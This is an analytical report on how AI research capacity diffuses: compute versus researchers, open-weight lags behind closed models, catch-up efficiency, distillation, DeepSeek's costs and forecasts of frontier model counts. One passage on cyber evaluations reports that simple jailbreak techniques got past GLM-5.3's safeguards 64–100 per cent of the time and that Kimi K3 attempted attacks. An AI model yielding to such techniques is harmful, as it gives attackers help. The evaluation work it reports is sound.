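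The planners forecast that by the early 1990s computers would reason from stored knowledge, converse in ordinary language and translate between languages. They chose logic programming, in which a programmer states facts and rules and the computer draws conclusions, and set out to build special hardware for it. They aimed for 100 million to 1 billion logical inferences a second, when existing machines reached 100,000 at most.

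In *The Fifth Generation* (1983), the computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum and the writer Pamela McCorduck warned Americans that Japan might take the lead in computing. Western governments started large programmes of their own, at least partly in response to Japan. The table gives approximate budgets, but only part of the Western money went to AI.

| Programme | Start | Budget |
|---|---|---|
| Fifth Generation, Japan | 1982 | ¥54 billion (about $400 million) over ten years |
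| Alvey Programme, Britain | 1983 | £350 million over five years, including industry's share |
| Strategic Computing, United States | 1983 | $1 billion over ten years |
| ESPRIT, European Community, first phase | 1984 | 1.5 billion ECU (the euro's predecessor) over five years, half from industry |

By 1992, ICOT had parallel machines that reached the lower end of its speed target, but it had not built anything like the forecast computers that could converse and translate. Companies saw little market for the machines, and the ministry offered the software free to anyone. A follow-up project then produced a version of ICOT's programming language for ordinary workstations.

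Those workstations had improved quickly because chip makers sold general-purpose processors in large numbers and could spend the revenue on better designs, while each special machine had only a few buyers. American companies that sold Lisp machines, computers designed for AI's main programming language, had already faced the same problem, and their market collapsed around 1987, when cheaper workstations could run the same programs about as well. Strategic Computing also fell well short of its aims for machine intelligence, although it paid for useful work on parallel computers, including the Connection Machine that later disappointed Moravec.

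The project counts against buying hardware in the hope that AI will follow, but it only partly supports the people-first view. ICOT had capable researchers from successful companies and a secure ten-year budget, and it still failed. The American and European programmes did not produce human-level AI either, so weak Japanese institutions can't be the main explanation.

ICOT may have lacked computing power. An ordinary computer needed about 100 to 1,000 instructions to make one inference, so ICOT's 100 million inferences a second were equivalent to at most 100,000 MIPS, a thousandth of Moravec's estimate for the brain. Institutions seem to have mattered in one respect, since the plan tied researchers to one method and one kind of machine for a decade, while people with cheap workstations could change direction.

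### What researchers say limits them

The best recent evidence for the view that people matter more than computers comes from CSET's *Compute Survey 2022*, which asked American AI researchers about their resources. CSET published the results in 2023 as *The Main Resource Is the Human*, and Gelles, Kinoshita and colleagues analysed the same responses in *Resource Democratization* (2024).

The survey team compiled addresses for 27,172 people at American institutions who had published in leading AI journals and conferences, and for 3,894 people in AI jobs in industry. The team received 410 complete responses and 123 partial ones, so fewer than 2 per cent replied if everyone on the lists was invited. About two-thirds of those who finished the survey were academics. The table compares respondents' answers about people, compute and data. In its last two rows, "people" means having more researchers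 in the field.

| | People | Compute | Data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very or extremely important to their most significant recent project | 90% | 52% | 51% |
| First spending priority if the project's budget doubled | 52% | about 20% | about 20% |
| Strongly agree that it drove AI progress in the past decade | 32% | 59% | 47% |
| Strongly agree that it will drive progress in the next decade | 35% | 40% | 44% |

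People come first in the rows about the respondents' own projects, but compute comes first in the row about the field's past progress. Most respondents evidently thought the advances that changed AI had needed more computing than their own work did. They had the highest hopes for better algorithms, which 53 per cent strongly expected to drive progress over the next decade.

The 90 per cent figure is weaker evidence than it seems, because hardly any research succeeds without skill. The budget question is more informative, since it made respondents choose. They also reported rejecting and abandoning projects more often for lack of data or available researchers than for lack of compute. Still, 76 per cent had at least sometimes revised a project because they had too little compute.

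Researchers also choose projects to suit their equipment, so a survey of current projects probably understates the effect of scarce compute. One respondent wrote, "I'm intentionally choosing the projects where I'm not blocked by these things". Such a researcher could truthfully report that compute never stopped a project, even though it had determined which projects they chose. Respondents who already used a lot of compute were more worried about future access, and the academics among them worried most.

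Gelles and colleagues found no significant difference between academics and industry researchers in the GPU-hours used by their most compute-intensive projects. But an hour on an old chip counts the same as an hour on a new one, and Gelles and colleagues acknowledge that academics may have been using cheaper, slower chips. Their finding may therefore be consistent with the roughly fivefold hardware gap that Besiroglu and colleagues found in conference papers.

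### What held back copies of GPT-3

Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, a 2022 study by Ben Cottier, ranks compute first and expertise second. Cottier did case studies of nine language models, including GPT-3. Seven were "GPT-3-like" by his definition, which required, among other things, at least 10²³ FLOP of training compute. The other two were weaker models included for other reasons. He estimated the models' compute, cost and core team size, and looked for what had helped or slowed their developers. By "diffusion" he means the spread of models, code, data and methods among developers, whereas Ding means the spread of a technology through an economy.

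Data cost little and developers had published most of the ideas, so neither was a serious obstacle to building a model like GPT-3. Publicity about what GPT-3 could do helped most, followed by sponsored compute and then free software for training large models. Cottier was 85 per cent confident that in the two years after GPT-3 no university, small company, independent group or state laboratory had developed a publicly known model like it alone. EleutherAI, an independent research collective, tried to copy GPT-3 with free computing from a cloud company, but its model reached only 20 billion parameters, about a ninth as many as GPT-3.

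Meta succeeded two years after GPT-3 appeared. Cottier's comparison of the two projects, with 90 per cent confidence intervals in brackets, is as follows.

| | GPT-3, 2020 | OPT-175B, 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Compute for the final training run | $12 million ($5–33 million) | $1.7 million ($1.5–2.3 million) |
| All compute, including experiments and failed attempts | $49 million ($15–130 million) | $6 million ($4–10 million) |
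| Core team | 25 people | 11 people |

The cost of the final run fell sevenfold, while the team shrank by just over half. Much of the saving came from newer chips, which could be up to six times as efficient as those OpenAI used. If this pattern holds generally, then as a capability gets older and cheaper, skilled people become a larger part of what a group still has to find. But this compares only two projects, and Meta already had experienced engineers, so a newcomer might need more than 11 people.

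Rethink Priorities also estimates how far money can replace experience. With a total compute budget of about $2 million, a group could have copied GPT-3 in 2022 only if it had talent and hardware found at the top three to seven AI laboratories. With about $10 million, it would have had room for more mistakes and less efficient training, and would have needed only about four people with two years of relevant experience between them.

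Cottier estimated that compute for an average project cost about 16 times as much as labour, with an interval of 3 to 81. He counted only salaries as labour costs, which understates how hard it is to find people with training that few organisations provide. He and his colleagues later found high staff costs for GPT-4 and Gemini, so the ratio has probably fallen since.

Some know-how also gets easier to acquire as engineers turn it into software. Nvidia published its code for training large language models, and several of the projects Cottier studied, including Meta's, used it. A graduate student who had copied GPT-2, GPT-3's predecessor, thought that a high-school student could do it with this code and enough money. This is less true of the newest methods, because leading developers now publish much less.

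Google and DeepMind already had the computers, engineers and data for a model like GPT-3, and Google researchers had introduced the transformer in 2017. Cottier judges that they were held back because they did not see how useful such models were or how predictably they improved with scale. This failure resembles the British navy's difficulty with the carrier, and it is the best example in his study for extending Horowitz's organisational argument to research. But DeepMind had a better model only seven months after OpenAI published GPT-3, and Cottier estimates that without OpenAI's papers another developer would have made the same discovery about six months later.

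### How both findings can be true

CSET surveyed researchers across AI, while Cottier chose his cases from the small part of the field where a single experiment can cost millions of dollars. A typical CSET respondent might have been studying robot control or medical images, and could do more with another colleague than with more chips. Gelles and colleagues accept that compute limits progress on large general-purpose models, but say this affects a small minority of AI researchers. Musser (2023), lead author of CSET's report, similarly calls language models "important but anomalous" and wants policy to serve the whole field.

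The two studies also made different comparisons. CSET asked people who already had research jobs and some equipment what they would like more of. Cottier compared groups that built a particular kind of model with groups that did not, so he could see a barrier that had kept whole organisations out. Neither study provides much evidence about countries with few AI researchers. CSET surveyed only the United States, which has an unusually large supply of researchers and chips.

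Whether people or computers matter more for the spread of research capacity depends on the kind of research. A country that wants a broad AI research community probably needs people first, and can start with modest machines. Training models near the frontier requires a very large compute budget, however good the researchers are. CSET warns that giving researchers more compute could widen the existing gap, because those who already use the most are probably readiest to use more.

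### Where experienced researchers go

Know-how can spread when people change jobs, but much of the recent movement has been between rich companies. In 2025, Meta recruited researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic for a new laboratory. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. A bonus of that size would exceed Singapore's entire budget for its national language-model programme. Money can evidently buy experience, but at these prices a shortage of experienced people favours the same few firms as a shortage of chips.

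Countries can also train their own researchers. The think tank MacroPolo tracked where people who published at the NeurIPS conference worked, as a rough guide to where the best researchers were. Between 2019 and 2022, the share working in the United States fell from about 59 to 42 per cent, while the share working in China rose from about 11 to 28 per cent.

Returning emigrants probably account for only a small part of China's gain. In 2025, the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace found that 87 of 100 leading Chinese researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019 still did. The same year, Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston of the Hoover Institution studied the careers of about 200 researchers who wrote DeepSeek's papers. More than half had never left China to study or work, and only about a quarter had any experience in the United States.

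DeepSeek's success suggests that people from outside the leading American laboratories can train advanced models. Its researchers could learn from published work and their own experiments. But China has many strong technical universities and large technology companies, so DeepSeek's success is weak evidence about countries that have neither.

The 2026 edition of Stanford HAI's index reports that the number of AI researchers moving to the United States has fallen steeply since 2017. This could leave more skilled people in other countries, unless AI systems take over much of the work. These researchers will still need large computers to learn how to train large models, and many may move to find them.

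## How quickly followers catch up

A developer with a hundredth of the leader's budget would need years to match today's best model if it relied only on falling costs. The followers that researchers can measure are months behind, but they have larger budgets and other kinds of help. Most are Chinese companies that publish open-weight models. Researchers measure the lag by taking an open model's score on a test, finding the first closed model (one whose parameters the developer keeps private) that scored at least as well, and counting the time between the two releases.

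### Lags measured in 2026

In May 2026, Jack Edwards and Luke Emberson of Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. They used the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which puts results from many benchmarks on one scale. The method comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, by Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025). It assumes that a model with capability C, on a benchmark of difficulty D, scores roughly

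score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

where α measures how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. A model whose capability equals the difficulty gets half marks. Fitting all these numbers at once makes it possible to compare models that never took the same test.

The four-month lag corresponded to a gap of 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart. Both figures can be right because the lag depends only on when the best closed model passed the open model's level. If closed models then improve a lot, the capability gap is large even though the lag is short. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) gives an example from another index. In June 2026, the Chinese model GLM-5.2 scored 51, matching a closed model 3.4 months older, but the best closed model scored 60.

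Estimates for single models are also imprecise. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released in April 2026, has an ECI of 151.6. That puts it between GPT-5, from August 2025, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro, from November 2025, so it was at least five months behind. But its confidence interval, 148.4 to 159.3, extends from below GPT-5's score to above that of GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released three days after Kimi K2.6.

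The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has measured the lag in hacking. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, puts the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as closed models released four months before it, and DeepSeek's V4-Pro did about as well as one released five months before it. AISI also had the models attack a simulated company network, a 32-step task that would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model almost seven months older. V4-Pro did worse than a closed model seven months older that was not itself at the frontier of hacking, so its lag on this test was longer than AISI's range. AISI considers the network results weaker evidence because it has few such networks.

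Other researchers have used different tests. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, used a general index from Artificial Analysis and counted the lag up to the day each model's weights became public. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, used a version of the ECI for hacking. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes a test of reasoning about photographs of IKEA furniture assembly. Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* describes an overall measure from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

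| Test | Open-weight model | Lag | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis index | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 days | Raschka |
| Artificial Analysis index | Amazon Ergo | 175 days | Raschka |
| ECI | Best models since January 2026 | 4 months on average | Epoch AI |
| Short hacking tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 months | AISI |
| Simulated network | GLM-5.2 | just under 7 months | AISI |
| Hacking version of the ECI | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months | Barry |
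| Furniture assembly | Best open-weight models | about 7 months | Epoch AI |
| CAISI's overall measure | DeepSeek V4 Pro | about 8 months | Digital Watch |

Raschka's figures give an open model's gap on the day of release, when it is smallest. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind on 4 November 2026. No better open model had appeared by 3 December, so the gap had grown to 93 days.

### Whether the lag is shrinking

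Lags are shorter than they were in 2023. According to *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, which uses a benchmark of machine-learning tasks, open models took more than a year to match GPT-4. DeepSeek's R1, the first really capable open reasoning model, arrived only four months after OpenAI's o1-preview. (Reasoning models work through a problem at length before they answer.)

There has been no clear trend since then. Epoch AI's estimate of the average lag has risen from three months to four, but the index has also changed, so the increase may not mean that the leaders are pulling away. GPT-5 and OpenAI's earlier model o3 were about 7 points apart in the older version of the index and are less than 3 points apart in the newer one.

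Dborin (2026), in *Prediction*, shows how much the measured lag depends on the choice of test. The lag on Artificial Analysis's headline index had been shrinking since the summer of 2024, and the line he fitted to it reached zero around 3 December 2026. He didn't believe this projection, and when he repeated the exercise on 18 separate benchmarks, the average lag stayed just under five months for the whole period. When Raschka published on 3 December, the best open model was still three months behind on a related index.

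Commentators drew opposite conclusions from Kimi K3.1 Pro. PYMNTS's *Open Models Crowd the Top as Kimi and Mistral Match the Frontier* reports that the gap narrowed, and cites a financial research benchmark on which Kimi beat OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* cites Artificial Analysis's general index, on which Kimi scored 47 and the leading closed model 65. It suggests that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind. These reports don't necessarily conflict, because a follower can match the leaders in one field while falling further behind in others.

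### Why estimates of algorithmic progress run from 3 to 60

Lags of a few months are hard to reconcile with the usual estimate that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor of about three each year. At that rate, a follower whose compute stayed at a tenth of the leader's present level would need 25 months to match today's frontier. If the required compute fell 60-fold a year, the follower would need less than seven months.

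The follower could also catch up by using more compute. If its compute grew fivefold a year, as compute for frontier training runs has, on top of a threefold gain from algorithms, the wait would shorten to about ten months. But compute for leading open models did not grow this fast in 2025. Epoch AI's estimates for such models from DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, Z.ai and OpenAI between May 2025 and January 2026 are nearly all between 4 and 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Over those eight months the best ECI among these models rose from 142 to 148.

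*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies risks from AI, argues for a rate that would fit such short lags. Ho, Denain and colleagues obtain estimates higher than the older threefold figure but broadly consistent with it. Much of the disagreement disappears once one separates frontier progress from catch-up progress. Frontier progress is how much a developer with nobody ahead to copy gains from better algorithms, while catch-up progress is how much less compute a later developer needs to reach a level someone has already reached.

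Followers should catch up faster for several reasons. The first model to reach a given level is rarely the cheapest possible, because its developer wanted to get there first and may have used compute on ideas that didn't help. A follower knows that the level can be reached and often knows roughly how to reach it. It can also train on the leader's outputs and concentrate on the skills that benchmarks test.

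Comparing only two models can give an implausibly fast rate of catch-up. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet took 3.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train. Three months later, DeepSeek released an updated R1 with the same ECI score that had taken 4 × 10²⁴, about an eighth as much. At that rate, the compute needed to reach a given score would fall nearly 4,000-fold in a year. Algorithms did not improve that fast. DeepSeek's methods were probably more efficient to begin with, and Claude may have had abilities that the index doesn't measure. An estimate of catch-up therefore needs to cover many models and find the one that reached a given score with the least compute at each date, rather than compare only the first model to reach that score with the next.

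Converting capability gains into equivalent compute adds more uncertainty. DeepSeek's V3.2, from December 2025, took about as much compute as the updated R1 and scored 4.3 points higher, a gain of about 8.3 points a year. That rate is equivalent to a sevenfold increase in compute each year if ten times as much compute normally adds 10 points, but a 46-fold increase if it adds only 5. Researchers who agree about how much models improved can therefore disagree widely about algorithmic efficiency.

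Some studies measure the size of models instead. Puri (2026), in *Small models, big threats*, collected scores for over 5,000 open models and found that the size needed to average 35 per cent on six benchmarks fell about tenfold in a year. Smaller models are easier to run on a laptop, but training costs may have fallen less than model size, because developers often train small models on more text to make up for their size. Puri also warns that developers may have tuned models to do well on the benchmarks.

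The catch-up rate is the relevant one for forecasting spread, but only while followers have leaders to catch up with. If the leaders stopped or completely hid their work, followers' progress would presumably slow towards the frontier rate.

### What followers can copy

A follower can improve its own methods, or it can build on others' work by using published methods, starting from an open-weight model, or training on a stronger model's outputs. Epoch AI argues that only the follower's own discoveries give it a real chance of overtaking the leaders.

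Scarce compute encourages developers to discover more efficient methods. DeepSeek developed a way to compress the information a model keeps in memory about earlier text. It also simplified reinforcement learning by scoring several answers to the same question against one another, so it doesn't need a second model to judge them. A developer with a smaller training run also loses less if a risky idea fails. But the leading developers can run more experiments and pay researchers more, and Epoch notes that the transformer-based language model, scaling laws and reasoning models all came from Google or OpenAI.

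Followers don't have to discover a published method themselves, and even a partial description can be enough for them to build on. In 2021, academics published RoseTTAFold, a protein-folding system modelled on DeepMind's AlphaFold 2, less than a year after DeepMind had shown its results and before it had released the details. RoseTTAFold scored 80 per cent on one measure of accuracy, compared with AlphaFold 2's 90, and used perhaps half the compute. However, leaders can also learn from followers' papers, and a follower that understood a new method on the day it appeared would still need perhaps three months to train a model with it.

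A follower that starts from an open-weight model avoids most of the cost of the initial training, but it depends on another developer choosing to pay for that training and release the weights.

Distillation, or training on a stronger model's outputs, depends most directly on a leader because the follower needs access to the stronger model. DeepSeek showed how well this can work by training smaller models from Alibaba's Qwen family on about 800,000 examples, mostly generated by its R1 model. Epoch AI compares these models on a school mathematics competition (AIME), a broader set of mathematics problems (MATH) and difficult science questions (GPQA). The sizes below count only the parameters that a model uses for each token.

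| Model | Parameters used per token | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Qwen trained on R1's outputs | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Qwen trained on R1's outputs | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Qwen trained on R1's outputs | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen trained on R1's outputs | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

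Even the smallest distilled model kept most of R1's ability on MATH, but it lost nearly two-thirds on AIME. Someone who looked only at MATH would therefore greatly overestimate how much compute distillation saves. Epoch roughly guesses that distillation saves several-fold across a broad range of skills, which narrows a tenfold gap in compute but doesn't close it.

The examples came to about 4 billion tokens, far fewer than the trillions used in initial training. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of training on Claude's outputs, and Epoch estimates that MiniMax might have obtained 100 billion tokens that way. A company that trains on another model's outputs probably still has to run its own large-scale reinforcement learning, because a model learns to reason in many settings partly through its own trial and error.

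### What DeepSeek paid for

DeepSeek's R1 caused a fall in technology shares in January 2025, partly because people believed it had cost less than $6 million. That figure comes from the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) and refers to V3, which DeepSeek used as the base for R1. DeepSeek calculated it by multiplying the hours its Nvidia H800 chips ran by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. It later published a similar figure for R1.

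| Stage | Chip-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| V3: initial training on 14.8 trillion tokens | 2,664,000 | $5.33 million |
| V3: training to handle longer texts | 119,000 | $0.24 million |
| V3: final training | 5,000 | $0.01 million |
| R1: further training on top of V3 | 147,000 | $0.29 million |
| Total | 2,935,000 | $5.87 million |

The figure is plausible. V3 uses 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token, and training takes about six floating-point operations (FLOP) per parameter per token, so training on 14.8 trillion tokens takes about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Epoch AI estimates 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP for R1 and, very speculatively, 4 × 10²⁵ for OpenAI's o1.

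DeepSeek said that its cost figure for V3 left out earlier research and experiments. The figure also excludes salaries. Denain and Wu found that final training runs took about 10 to 23 per cent of R&D compute spending at three other developers. If DeepSeek was similar, its R&D compute for V3 cost roughly $25 million to $60 million, which is still little compared with what the leaders spend.

A newcomer would also have needed the computers and the people. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s in a little under two months. The company grew out of High-Flyer, a Chinese hedge fund that had already built a cluster of about 10,000 Nvidia A100 chips for its own work. SemiAnalysis, an outside analysis firm, estimated in January 2025 that the two companies had spent about $1.6 billion on servers, a figure that covers much more than V3. DeepSeek's researchers had also trained several language models before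 V3.

OpenAI's o1, announced in September 2024, showed that a reasoning model was possible, but OpenAI didn't explain how it worked, so DeepSeek had to invent its own method. Its researchers gave V3 problems with answers that a program could check, rewarded correct answers, and found that the model learned to reason at greater length. According to Raschka, the resulting model, R1, came 130 days after the first closed model to reach the same score. R1 is strong evidence that a well-equipped follower can catch up using a fraction of the leader's compute, but it doesn't show that $6 million would have been enough for a group that started with nothing.

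### A reasoning model for $450

Also in January 2025, a group at the University of California, Berkeley, released Sky-T1, a reasoning model trained for less than $450. That paid for eight H100 chips for 19 hours. Sky-T1 roughly matched o1-preview on mathematics tests but did much worse on graduate-level science questions.

The group started from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Alibaba. It collected 17,000 worked solutions, mostly to mathematics and programming problems. Another Alibaba model, QwQ, wrote the solutions, and OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini reformatted them. The group discarded those with wrong answers and trained Qwen on the rest.

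If the chips ran at 40 per cent of their listed speed, the $450 training run used about 2 × 10²⁰ operations. Alibaba had trained Qwen2.5 on up to 18 trillion tokens, which for a model of this size takes about 3.5 × 10²⁴ operations, some 16,000 times as many. The $450 therefore paid for only the last step of a process that had already cost millions of dollars. The run also did not produce a better reasoner than QwQ that the group could use to train its next model. That would have required a stronger teacher or much more reinforcement learning.

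The Sky-T1 group published its data and code, so other researchers could repeat the work and vary it cheaply. This let them study how models learn to reason, but it didn't give them the means to train a model like Qwen from scratch.

### Whether benchmarks flatter followers

DeepSeek's V4 looks close to the frontier on the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to report. CAISI tested it on others, including a software engineering test that developers had not seen, and found it behind American models on several. CAISI had committed to its benchmarks in advance, so it could not have picked the ones that made V4 look bad. All developers like to report their best results, but a follower that trains on a leader's outputs may do particularly well on familiar kinds of problem and worse on new ones.

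Results for Moonshot's Kimi K3 differed just as much. According to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026), it beat the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI at front-end coding (building the part of a website that users see) in tests by the evaluator Arena. In a joint test of its hacking ability published a week later (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026), Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent on a benchmark of 41 flaws in the software that runs Google's Chrome browser. The Decoder reports that the leading American models averaged 76 per cent. Kimi never gained full control of the target, while the strongest models did so for 20 of the 41 flaws on average.

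The testers switched off the American models' safeguards, so these results compare what the models can do, not what the public can get from them. An attacker might get more help from a weaker open model than from a stronger closed one that refuses. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) report in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64 and 100 per cent of the time in simulated tests. Anthropic competes with open models, which could bias its findings, but UK AISI and CAISI also found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks.

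Some errors go the other way. AISI thinks it may have slightly underestimated open models because it made no special effort to get the best out of them. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that each benchmark suits models from a particular period, so a single set cannot fairly compare models from several years. An old test hides the gap once both models score near full marks, and if the follower scores close to zero on a very hard new test, the result reveals little about how far behind it is.

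### Models that the leaders hold back

Public lags are measured between release dates, but a developer may have a model for months before releasing it. Raschka cautions that companies may have had private models that reached the scores he uses at earlier dates. The true lag between two developers is the public lag plus the time the leader held back its model, minus the time the follower held back its own. If the public lag is four months, and the leader waited three months before release while the follower waited one, the true lag is six months.

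Followers do delay releasing the weights of finished models. Moonshot made Kimi K3 available on 16 July 2026 but planned to publish its weights only by 27 July. @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に*, summarising an analysis by the research firm RedMonk, reports that the wait between announcement and release of weights has generally lengthened, and that commercial reasons have increasingly replaced safety reviews as the cause. The wait delays people who want to run an open model, but it shouldn't count against the developer's research capacity, because the model already exists.

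The leaders probably hold back more. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it described as the first model able to build sophisticated attacks on software from start to finish without help, and gave access only to selected defenders. Raschka counts only publicly available models, so he doesn't measure lag from the announcement of a restricted model like this. Fasano and colleagues say that GLM-5.3 had similar abilities within five months. They mean the same kind of ability, not an equal score, and Barry's estimate of six to seven months is a better guide to GLM-5.3's lag in hacking.

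Restricting access to a model also makes it harder for followers to learn from it. Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic strengthened its defences against distillation in October 2026, and that tighter American rules on renting chips to Chinese companies may have delayed Z.ai's next models. The suggested nine-month lag is a projection from these two changes, and nobody has yet measured it. If the leaders start keeping their best models private, followers would lose their best source of training data and fall further behind. The published lag might shrink even so, because the comparison would leave out the strongest models.

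## How many developers can work near the frontier

Measured lags describe only the developers closest behind the leaders. If three companies are four months behind and everyone else is years behind, research capacity has spread much less than if fifty companies are that close. Few forecasters have tried to predict the number of developers near the frontier. More often they predict how many models will take more than a given amount of compute to train, partly because regulators need to know. The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on general-purpose models that take more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train, about half the compute used to train GPT-4. An American rule issued in January 2025, since withdrawn, used a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP.

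### From total compute to a number of models

Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast these numbers up to the end of 2028. They took past trends from Epoch AI's database of notable models and ran a simulation 1,000 times. It has four steps:

1. Project the compute used for all AI work, which grows about 4.1-fold a year.
2. Set aside a share for training models that developers release. The share is 40 per cent in 2025 and 2026, then 30 per cent. The rest goes to experiments, serving customers and other uses.
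3. Choose how much of the training compute the largest run takes. The simulation draws this at random from between 5 and 50 per cent, with a typical value of 16.
4. Divide the training compute among runs of different sizes. Between 2017 and 2023, developers spent roughly ten times as much compute on each size class as on the class ten times smaller. About 90 per cent therefore goes to runs within a factor of ten of the largest, and about 9 per cent to the next class down. The simulation adds models to each class until they use up its compute.

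Anyone can then count the models above a given line. The table shows the median forecasts, with 90 per cent intervals in brackets.

| | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 10²⁵ FLOP, total to date | 45 (32–64) | 77 (51–119) | 117 (76–201) | 165 (103–306) |
| Above 10²⁶ FLOP, total to date | 7 (3–11) | 24 (12–38) | 47 (27–81) | 81 (45–148) |
| Above 10²⁷ FLOP, total to date | 0 (0–0) | 2 (0–5) | 10 (1–20) | 27 (9–56) |
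| Within a factor of ten of the largest run, new that year | 14 (7–25) | 15 (6–29) | 16 (7–31) | 15 (7–35) |

The number of models above any fixed threshold rises steeply, while the number near the largest run stays at about 15 a year. The table exaggerates this contrast because it compares running totals with yearly figures, but the contrast remains when both are counted yearly. The medians imply that developers will release about 22 new models above 10²⁵ FLOP in 2025 and 48 in 2028.

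Kumar and Manning also checked their method against 2020 to 2023, and the intervals contained every observed count. They call this considerable evidence for the forecast, but it is weaker than that because they had fitted the trends to those same years and some intervals are very wide. For example, the interval for the number of models near the largest run in 2023 was 5 to 35, and the true number was 11. The database also leaves out many smaller models. When they corrected for this by assigning a larger share of compute to smaller models, the median forecast for 10²⁵ FLOP in 2028 rose from 165 to 359.

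Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) starts from the largest run instead. It estimates that run's compute by multiplying investment in the biggest cluster by hardware price-performance and the length of the run, then distributes a projected number of models below that maximum as they were distributed in the past. The median forecast is about 30 models above 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2027 and 235 by 2030, but 11 near the largest run in 2030. Under its conservative and aggressive scenarios, the 2030 figures range from 61 to 528 above the threshold and from 3 to 56 near the largest run.

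Epoch AI tested its method on years it had not used to fit the trends. With data up to 2022, it predicted the number of new models in 2024 to within 5 on average across four thresholds. With data only up to 2019, the average error was 8.5. This is a better test than Kumar and Manning's, but both forecasts use the same database, so their rough agreement is not independent confirmation.

### Why one count climbs while the other stays flat

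Suppose six developers each train one model a year, each time using five times as much compute as the year before. Training compute in this invented example is given in units of 10²⁵ FLOP.

| Developer | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 20 | 100 |
| B | 2 | 10 | 50 |
| C | 0.5 | 2.5 | 12.5 |
| D | 0.3 | 1.5 | 7.5 |
| E | 0.1 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| F | 0.05 | 0.25 | 1.25 |
| **Runs above 10²⁵ FLOP** | **2** | **4** | **6** |
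| **Runs within a factor of ten of the largest** | **3** | **3** | **3** |

The number of runs above the fixed line triples, although no developer has narrowed its gap with any other. Developer F crosses the line in year 3 with a run one-eightieth the size of A's, the same ratio as in year 1.

The historical record looks similar. In Kumar and Manning's data, the total number of models trained with more than 10²³ FLOP rose from 2 in 2020 to 54 in 2023. Over those four years, the annual number of new models trained with at least a tenth as much compute as the largest run was 7, 19, 16 and 11.

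People can therefore cite the same forecast to argue that AI research is opening up, because the fixed count rises from 45 models to 165, or that it is closing, because the relative count stays at 15. The fixed count is right for questions about a fixed capability, such as how many developers could build a model with some dangerous skill. If anything, it understates the spread, because better algorithms let developers get more out of 10²⁵ FLOP each year. The relative count is more useful for judging how many developers could help advance the frontier. By 2030, the number of models near the largest run hardly affects Epoch AI's count above 10²⁶ FLOP, because the frontier will have moved well beyond that threshold.

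However, the flat line in Kumar and Manning's forecast is mostly an assumption. Runs within a factor of ten of the largest receive about 90 per cent of training compute, and their typical size is about 0.32 times the largest. If the largest run takes a share *s* of all training compute, the number of such runs is roughly

0.9 ÷ (0.32 × *s*) = 2.8 ÷ *s*

Total compute cancels out of the formula, so the number of models depends on *s*, the largest run's share of training compute. The formula gives 56 models if *s* is 5 per cent, about 18 at the typical value of 16 per cent, and about 6 at 50 per cent. Because Kumar and Manning draw *s* from the same range every year, the count stays roughly level. They expect more developers to train at the largest scales, so they chose a distribution that favours low values of *s*. But past values give little guidance, since GPT-3 took 46 per cent of the training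 compute in the database for 2020 and the largest run of 2024 took about 10 per cent.

### Thirty-three models, twelve developers

In June 2025, Epoch AI listed 33 models that had probably taken at least 10²⁵ FLOP to train. This was almost exactly in line with Kumar and Manning's median forecasts of 23 for the end of 2024 and 45 for the end of 2025. The count could be higher, because Epoch could not rule out another 22 models.

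The 33 models came from only twelve developers. OpenAI made eight, Google six and Anthropic five. Inflection, Meta, Mistral, xAI and Z.ai made two each, and Aramco, ByteDance, Huawei and Nvidia made one each. A running total also never falls when a developer drops out, so it still includes Inflection, an American start-up, although two of its three founders and most of its staff left for Microsoft in 2024.

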